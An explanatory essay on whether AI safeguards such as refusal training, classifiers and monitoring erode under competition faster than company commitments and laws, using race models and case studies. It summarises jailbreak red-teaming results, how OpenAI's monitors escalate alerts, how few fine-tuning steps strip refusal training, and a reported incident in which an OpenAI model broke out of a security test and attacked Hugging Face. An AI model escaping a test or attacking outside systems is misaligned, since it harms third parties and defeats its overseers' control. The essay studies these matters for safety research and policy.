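# Do Technical AI Safeguards Erode Under Competition as Fast as Regulations Do?

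## What it means for a safeguard or a rule to erode

Developers and governments limit the harm that artificial intelligence can do mainly through technical safeguards and rules. A technical safeguard is a measure built into a model or the system around it, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, blocking certain outputs, or monitoring what users do. A rule is a written constraint on the developer, either a company's own commitment or a law. Both can erode, which means they protect less over time because someone removes, weakens or bypasses them, or because they no longer apply. Competition gives AI companies, and the countries they work in, a reason to drop precautions that their rivals do without.

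People often assume that technical safeguards withstand this pressure better than rules do. A company can quickly rewrite its policy and a new president can easily cancel a predecessor's order, but engineering that works seems to keep working whoever is in charge. If that is right, a year spent on safety engineering gives more lasting protection than a year spent on legislation. The assumption is older than AI, and the two writers who did most to make it respectable were both more doubtful about it than their readers have tended to be.

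### Where the assumption comes from

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). He explained his reasoning the following year in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966). Social problems exist, he argued, because many people, each acting alone, behave in ways that hurt everyone. Laws and education try to change all those people's motives, which is slow and often fails. Solving a technical problem requires far fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy.

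Weinberg best illustrates durability with birth control. The pill works only if the user stays motivated every day, while an intra-uterine device needs one decision. Similarly, a safer car protects a drunk driver whom no road-safety campaign has persuaded. A measure has more chances to lapse if people must keep choosing it than if they choose it once. A company's promise to test every new model is like the pill, since somebody has to keep it at each release.

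Yet Weinberg called technological fixes "incomplete and metastable". In physics, a metastable state survives small disturbances but collapses under a larger one. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which had imposed a peace he thought fragile. He granted his critics that putting a fix into effect takes social action, and that social engineering would eventually be necessary. He promised only that technology would "buy time".

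The second source is the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in the late 1990s that software governs behaviour much as law does. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, gives "code regulates" as the first of Lessig's two insights. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, illustrated the idea with a speed bump, which makes drivers obey a speed limit but also delays ambulances. In a short essay for general readers, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) used the internet's basic protocols as his example. They carried data without identifying the sender or inspecting the content, so governments found it hard to control who said what. Many people concluded that the internet was free by nature and would stay that way.

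Lessig thought that conclusion was dangerous because "the code is not fixed". Businesses were already adding layers that identified users and rated content, without any government telling them to. Those layers would protect privacy only if the market or the law gave the people writing them an incentive to do so. He cited RealJukebox, a music program that secretly sent its maker information about what was on users' hard disks. When outsiders discovered the practice, the company defended it and then promised to stop. On Lessig's account, code firmly constrains its users but does little to constrain its owners. The point about owners is more relevant to AI because they are the ones under competitive pressure.

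Writers on AI have since argued both sides. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or changing databases, makes a case that technical safeguards can last. It concedes that filters and safety training cannot guarantee control over such actions, and proposes a structure through which every action must pass, so that the system enforces its policy with mathematical certainty. The paper adds that the structure would enforce a bad policy just as reliably as a good one. The certainty applies only to enforcement, and only while the structure is in place, so an owner can still loosen the policy or build a product without the structure.

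The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a different reason. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners, but they make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. If they are right, a safeguard can stay intact and still protect against little. Their argument concerns people who misuse a model's outputs, while *The Two Boundaries* concerns actions that a system takes by itself, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

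*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, argues that solving the technical problem of safe AI would not reduce the competitive pressure to be first. A developer with a perfect safeguard would still have to decide whether to use it, and the safer system's extra cost, delay or lost performance (its safety tax) would still be a reason not to.

### How a model is trained, and where its safeguards sit

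A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes two broad stages of training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they shape it for use.

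Much of post-training is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans. Fine-tuning can use examples of good answers, or rewards and penalties that are often based on people's ratings of the model's answers.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that uses examples and ratings to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Developers strengthen it by collecting attacks that got past it and training the model on those too. Refusal training changes the same parameters that any later fine-tuning changes.

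A filter, also called a classifier, is separate software that checks each request or answer and blocks the unacceptable ones. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but filters use extra computing power and some attacks get through. Monitoring looks for patterns across a longer record, such as a user's history or the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than judging requests one at a time, because an account under suspicion may have made hundreds of queries. Developers often combine these measures so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others.

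Safety tests measure what a model can do, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and how easily its safeguards break. Tests don't block anything themselves, so they protect people only if the results are accurate and someone acts on them.

How long these safeguards last depends heavily on who holds the model. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can keep filters and monitoring running and fix a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its refusal training is contained in the weights, but a user who runs a private copy can leave out the developer's filters, and the developer cannot see what that user does.

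### Company commitments, statutes and executive orders

Rules differ in who can change them, and company commitments are the easiest to change. Many are now safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Other commitments are pledges to governments, such as those that leading developers made at the White House in July 2023. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which reviews such arrangements, finds that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that no outside body can demand a justification or impose a penalty. It also credits developers with building more testing than any law required.

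A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In general only the legislature can rewrite it, although courts can strike it down and a higher level of government can sometimes override it. Several American states have passed statutes on advanced AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all mainly about transparency. He also complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. That slowness may also protect existing laws, since a legislature that needs years to pass a law may need years to repeal it.

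An executive order is a president's instruction to government agencies. It needs no vote, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. A 2026 Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation describes a US administration that rescinded earlier safety requirements and moved to override state rules. The president also withdrew an ambitious draft of one order and issued a scaled-back version, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership.

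That explanation is an example of what the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country makes itself secure by dismantling safety oversight to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this belief is false and that it has spread among policymakers worldwide since 2022. If Abiri is right about the spread, rivalry between countries puts pressure on statutes and orders much as rivalry between companies puts pressure on their commitments.

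### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Loss of protection takes four forms, and each has a version for safeguards and a version for rules.

| Outcome | Technical safeguard | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Someone fine-tunes an open-weight model until it no longer refuses | A president revokes an order |
| Weakened | A developer sets a filter to block less | A company narrows the conditions under which it will delay a release |
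| Bypassed | A user words a request so that the model fails to refuse it | A developer moves work to a country with looser law |
| No longer applied | A user runs a model without its developer's monitoring | A law stays in force but officials stop enforcing it |

It helps to separate the forms of erosion because some are easier to detect than others. The revocation of an order is a public event with a date. A company may weaken a filter slightly without leaving any trace outside the company, and the text of a law stays the same when officials stop enforcing it. Any count of erosion will therefore include removals more reliably than weakened safeguards or unenforced laws.

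Time to failure is the time from a measure taking effect to a defined loss of its protection, and it depends heavily on how that loss is defined. Most refusal training fails almost at once if one successful attack counts as failure, but it may last far longer if failure means that an ordinary user can reliably get harmful answers. Some measures have not failed when observation ends. Only a minimum lifetime is known for these censored cases, and any survival comparison has to allow for that. The definition also doesn't cover a law that a legislature postpones before its start date, because the law had not yet taken effect.

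Cost to undo is what it takes to defeat or cancel a safeguard or rule. For a safeguard, that is mostly money, computing power and skill. For a rule, it is votes, lawsuits or damage to a reputation, so the two can't be compared exactly. The share of commitments weakened applies to documents, and is the fraction of a policy's separate promises that are weaker in the new version than in the old. Trivial and vital promises count equally unless the person counting weights them differently.

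Reversibility is whether lost protection can be restored, and how soon. A developer can patch a closed model for all its users. Bengio and colleagues note that once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy. Hosting sites can still take the model down, which deters many casual users. A company can restore a deleted promise in a day, but this doesn't affect models it released in the meantime, so a lapse can have permanent effects even when the rule itself is easy to restore.

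### Three causes that look alike

Competition, deliberate attack and honest revision can all reduce protection, and they call for different remedies. People often attribute every loss of protection to competition.

Commercial competition erodes a measure when keeping it places a burden on a developer that its rivals do not bear. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that when one company retreats from a measure, the others have a market incentive to follow. For example, Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions for delaying a dangerous model and tied them to whether it still held a significant lead.

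Some users deliberately attack a safeguard to get what it withholds, usually with a jailbreak, a request designed to get past a model's safety training. Bengio and colleagues report that one public exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes an arms race in which defenders mostly react: even bloggers can maintain working jailbreaks, while each defence takes substantial effort and generalises poorly to other attacks. By early 2026 the success rate of attacks had been falling, according to Bengio and colleagues, though it was still relatively high.

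Revision through learning happens when evidence shows that a measure was wrong for its purpose. It can tighten or loosen protection. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor played down the worry about biological weapons, arguing that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. In 2025 several companies tested new models, could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices, and released them with additional safeguards. Amodei describes a similar change of mind about rules. Anthropic at first backed only transparency laws, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and supported mandatory testing once its own models had shown serious cyber capabilities.

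One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine the same developer without rivals. Commercial pressure to cut corners would largely disappear, but attackers would carry on as before, and testing would still produce evidence. In real cases the causes can combine, as when a company hurrying to compete leaves a known weakness unpatched and attackers exploit it. Competition is hardest to distinguish from learning. A company that loosens a commitment to keep up with a rival has an incentive to say that it learned something, and sometimes it did, so its own explanation is weak evidence. Better evidence is whether it published the findings behind the change, and whether it ever makes revisions that cost it money.

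## How competition reduces spending on safety

Safeguards take up resources that a less careful rival can use to win customers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls this burden the safety tax, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and measures it against an equivalent system that has not been aligned with human values. The tax includes chips that run filters and monitors when they could be serving customers, weeks of testing, and the loss of customers who leave because the model refuses too many requests.

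A developer's spending on safety can fall because its engineers find a cheaper way to provide the same protection, or because it provides less protection. It is impossible to tell from cost figures alone which one happened.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the formal work on this problem builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses its safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety, and its score is the difference:

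score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, and this reduction is the safety tax. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

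Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In one version of the race, every team knows every other team's capability. The paper gives a one-sentence reason for the equilibrium in this version, but it can be derived in a few steps. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s.

1. To win, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff from winning.
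2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, for an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.
3. The runner-up therefore accepts defeat as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it goes up to that limit:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by dropping its safety to 0.1, for a payoff of 0.1, but losing also gives it 0.1 (half of the leader's 0.2), so it has no reason to do so. If the leader chose a safety of 0.3, the runner-up could win with a safety of about 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2, compared with 0.15 for losing. The leader accepts the 80% risk because a more cautious choice would let a less safe competitor win. At this enmity, it could be fully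 safe only with a lead of at least 0.5.

Averaged over the teams' possible capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the number of teams and their enmity, or how much they mind losing. If µ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the formulas give a risk of 83% for two teams and 92% for five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team risk to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the two-team risk at full enmity is 75% instead of 83%. Later work partly contradicts this finding. Jensen and colleagues cite a model in which public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners nearly guarantees a win.

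In the example, halving the tax would raise the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead. If a unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit, the same four steps would give the leader a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

Safety also improves when firms have less to lose from a rival winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If firms pledge half and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32. But the promise is itself a rule, and by the time the winner has to honour it, that firm may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

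Nobody can measure a real company's lead or enmity on these scales, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of each effect. The model also has only one race, one choice of safety level and no customers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the same logic to an extreme, arguing that players who see coming second as infinitely bad will race however large the catastrophe is. Few companies are in that position, though some governments may believe they are.

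### Cheaper chips and favoured developers

Armstrong and colleagues assign capability to developers at random. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers instead buy capability in the form of computing power (compute), and each divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

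The results depend on three numbers. Safety grows with the compute a developer spends on it at a rate set by α, and performance does the same at a rate set by β. Theரthird number, θ, is the size of the safety tax, which is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. When two developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

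If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by k, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of k to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling the compute doubles the result. A developer that quadruples both budgets then halves its odds of avoiding a disaster if θ is 2, and improves them by about 41% if θ is 0.5. Cheaper chips, which let everyone buy more, therefore reduce safety when the tax is high and increase it when the tax is low. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how safety grows with compute, so nobody knows which of these effects cheaper chips would have on the industry.

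The same analysis covers subsidies, such as a government or cloud company selling compute cheaply to one developer. A big enough subsidy can make a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make things worse. When the tax is high, helping a developer that is behind narrows the gap, and both developers then take less care over safety. Backing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces safety too, so supporting the most responsible company may not make the race safer.

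### Racing with a fixed safety budget

A company can become less safe without cutting its safety budget if it develops AI faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the general argument that racing gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, so they make less safety progress before the next level arrives.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this effect with a model of three competing companies, or labs. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety and chooses how much of the rest to spend on making its AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that goes slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage.

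A racing lab has two reasons to move faster than the labs as a group would like. It bears only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and a head start improves its chance of winning the market. Gan combines these into a hurdle, which is how much accumulated danger would have to fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. If all three labs had to move at the same pace, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month, which reflects ordinary impatience. For a racing lab it is about 8.3%, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the chance of winning the market.

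In Gan's model, racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs keeping a common pace take 69 months with a 6% chance. Only the common-pace figures are results. Gan took the racing figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the prize so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is instead 25%, a common pace lowers it to about 4%, which is a smaller but still large reduction.

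When Gan forces every lab in the model to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs race harder, and capability research goes from 50% of their compute to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, whereas the same safety budget at a common pace would bring it down to 4%. More safety spending still helps, but competing labs use part of the benefit to move faster. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Its terms include safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

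Restraint by one lab also reduces the risk. If one of the three slows to the common pace, its rivals cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is a little over a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

### When competition raises safety

Labs in Gan's model get nothing from their customers, and Armstrong's race has no customers. Adding customers to these models can reverse the result. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. The tax is then small or even negative, because a car that crashes is a worse product.

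Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI provider whose customers are competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training, and since accidents cost money, the safer agency can take business from the others. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. If two firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the amount of safety data halves accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms invest about 29% more in safety than the level that would be most profitable for the industry.

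The provider, by contrast, suffers no direct loss from accidents. It benefits from safety only through higher fees, which it must negotiate with each firm. Because the firms keep part of the value that a safer model creates, the provider may invest too little in safety. Competition's second effect works against safety by reducing the profits that pay for safety training, and each firm invests less as more firms enter the market. In Tsoy's model, a binding minimum standard raises safety, though a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. This differs from an earlier model, in which weak regulation can backfire.

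Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training doesn't make a model less useful. Those choices explain much of the difference between Tsoy's model and the race models. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice hears about it from angry customers, but if a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, the victims are strangers and the person paying for the chatbot got what he wanted.

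The chance of being caught is a second reason for firms to act safely. *To regulate or not* (2019) models another race, in which developers who skip precautions move faster and save money, but they alone bear the risk of disaster, which grows with how often they skip. Being caught can also penalize developers when the damage falls on other people, as it did the makers of RealJukebox, the music program in Lessig's essay. So competition should favour the safeguards whose absence customers or investigators can see. A filter against weapons questions is hard to see when it works, but customers notice when it refuses an innocent question. The market therefore pushes developers to make filters less intrusive, whether or not it rewards them for having filters.

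### Making the same safeguard cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how far the tax imposed by one safeguard can fall. They filter questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly target universal jailbreaks, single methods of attack that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained them on examples that an AI model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

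Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its classifier system. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, acknowledges that the prototype used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. A revised version stopped over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

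Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that those costs made the system less practical to deploy, and they report three redesigns.

| System | Compute, as a share of the previous generation's | High-risk weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
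| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first redesign gave more protection but used more compute. Attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless to a filter that couldn't see the question, so the redesign used a classifier that read both and was harder to fool. The second redesign reduced compute by having a small classifier check all traffic and pass about 10% of it to the larger one. Better models and engineering also contributed to the reduction.

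The last step replaced the small classifier with a probe, a very simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses the results of calculations the model has already made. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 calculations for each word or piece of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic had earlier found that probes could match a classifier 2% of the size of the main model with virtually no extra compute.

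The 3.5% figure is relative to the compute used by the previous classifiers, not the compute used to run the model. If the previous classifiers added roughly a quarter to the model's compute, the new ones add a little under 1%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a similar figure of about 1% additional compute. This estimate is rough because the two papers didn't test identical systems.

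Attackers found serious weaknesses at a lower rate after each step, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But the final version had one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts and the first redesign had two in 226,000, which are too few to show that the final version is stronger. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and expert attackers outside its reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the system became far cheaper than the 2025 version without becoming noticeably weaker against this kind of attack.

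### Doing less

The best-known complaints about a company doing less safety work concern OpenAI. In 2023 it formed the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. *Strategic Preemption* cites the 2024 resignations of team researchers who said that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety as evidence that companies trade safety for speed. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, relying on unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with one of the departing leaders that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

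Companies can also cut testing time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

OpenAI's reply could be true. Engineers at Anthropic cut the computing power needed to run a filter by more than nine-tenths in about a year, and a company might shorten its tests in a similar way. But Anthropic also published a measure of how well the filter protected, while the reports about testing give only the number of days. A shorter test might find the same dangers faster or miss the ones that take weeks to find, and its length doesn't show which. Resignations are even weaker evidence. They show that people who knew the work thought the company had its priorities wrong, but a safety team can shrink while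 its remaining members get more compute, or keep its size and lose influence.

### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI paused some training and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). One of its models had broken out of a security test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had then found early signs that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks.

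Much of the new effort went into monitoring what models do during training and testing. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated on monitoring the uses it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model could use tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now requires monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning (training by rewards and penalties) with models at or above the level of Sol. It also monitors every use of Astra that involves tools.

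Like Anthropic's classifiers, the system starts with detectors that use little compute and read the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. If an alert indicates that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

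OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (the work a model does to produce its outputs), with large differences between workloads. Some reports suggested that the percentage applied more broadly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* first reports the figure correctly, but then describes monitoring as using a fifth of an entire computing cluster. If the monitored work takes 100 units of compute, monitoring takes 20 more, which is a sixth of the combined 120. If that work were only a tenth of everything the company ran, monitoring would add 2% to its total. OpenAI hasn't published the share, so outsiders can't calculate how much monitoring adds to the company's total compute.

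OpenAI's 20% figure for the compute cost of its safety monitoring also excludes delays. OpenAI says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a spokesperson described the monitoring as a cost of internal research. Another report quoted the spokesperson as saying customers would not pay for it directly.

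OpenAI took on this cost while under commercial pressure. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (刘, 2026) relayed reports that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue was above $11.5 billion.

A simple race model would predict that a company in that position would spend less on safety. The most likely reason OpenAI didn't is that the attack had hit another company and the public knew about it, so a second one would have been expensive. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act, since a model that can break out of a test can damage its owner's systems too. Some commenters whom Liu quotes suggested that safety might be an excuse for pausing a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't rule that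 out, but it would explain a pause better than it explains weeks of security engineering and an added monitoring cost on research.

### Whether the cheap safeguards last

The race models give a reason to expect safeguards with low overhead to last longer, because a developer gains little by dropping them. Anthropic's classifiers fit this prediction. The company's researchers regarded an overhead of 23.7% as an obstacle to using them, and in December 2025 they ran a month-long trial of a version with about 1% overhead on real traffic to one of its main models.

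The evidence is thin, however, covering only a couple of companies over about two years. OpenAI's expanded monitoring dates only from August 2026, so it is too early to tell how long it will last. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with companies making a safeguard cheaper because they have already decided to keep it. Sharma and colleagues note that they developed the first classifiers as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. In that case, a rule helped keep the safeguard in place while it was expensive, and engineering then made it less dependent on the rule.

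If a safeguard is cheap to run, its owner has less reason to remove it to save money, but low cost gives it no other protection. Attackers don't care what a filter costs to run, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out a cheap filter as easily as an expensive one.

Some precautions can't be made less burdensome in the same way, because they work by giving developers time. A probe can check an answer with very little compute, but studying a new model for a month before training a stronger one delays the stronger one by a month. In Gan's model, that month makes the next stage safer, but a rival can use it to get ahead. Testing periods and pauses are therefore more exposed to competition than filters are, and engineers can do little to change that.

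OpenAI's monitoring is somewhere in between. Cheaper detectors could lower the 20% figure, as they did at Anthropic, although investigating a long series of actions is harder than checking an answer for information about weapons. OpenAI could also lower it by monitoring less thoroughly. In its August announcement, the company estimated the cost of monitoring but not how much misbehaviour the monitors catch. Without that second estimate, a cut in protection would look the same as an improvement in efficiency.

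## How further training removes a model's safeguards

Refusal training works by changing a model's parameters, so anyone who can train the model further can undo it. It is often the only safeguard that people who download an open-weight model need to remove. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much further training this requires, and in most of their experiments very little was enough.

### Why refusal training is shallow

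Refusal training changes whether a model answers. What the model learned in pre-training, some of it from dangerous material, stays in the parameters.

Refusal training may change a model very little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models from Meta and Google with the base models they were built from. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model differed mainly in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on what it has already written, so an answer that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions.

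Starting answers with a refusal was enough to make the base models look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers made it begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to how developers train models. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help and then refuses. Training also rewards and penalises answers the model itself produces, but once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to refuse after it has started to help.

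Shallow safety training is easy to reverse. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests. The rate rose to 22.4% after two steps (updates of the parameters), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six steps are far too few to teach a model much about crime or weapons, so it must have known most of this material already. The researchers also trained models to recover after beginning a harmful answer, which made them more resistant to several common attacks. Two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper proposing another defence, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

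### How much a stripped model gives away

The first cost figures for removing a model's safety training date from 2023 and 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and that another team needed roughly 100 examples to undo safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a case that took ten examples and less than $0.20, spent on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

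Those experiments established that removal was cheap, but a model that agrees to everything is dangerous only if it knows something. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure both. The researchers, who work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, published their results in July 2025. They score a model with a simple product:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

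Compliance is the share of 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of related technical knowledge. Models rarely refuse the WMDP questions because they are harmless. The safety gap is how much the product of compliance and accuracy changes when the model's safeguards are removed.

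Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests with their safeguards in place, while models with their safeguards removed answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest.

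Multiplying those accuracies by 95% compliance gives 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, while most of the intact models score below 0.05. The gap widens with size because larger models know more and refusal training hides that knowledge equally well at every size. The Qwen models followed the same pattern. A developer that tests only the intact model would see a low score whatever the model's size, and would learn almost nothing about what the model could do with its refusal training removed.

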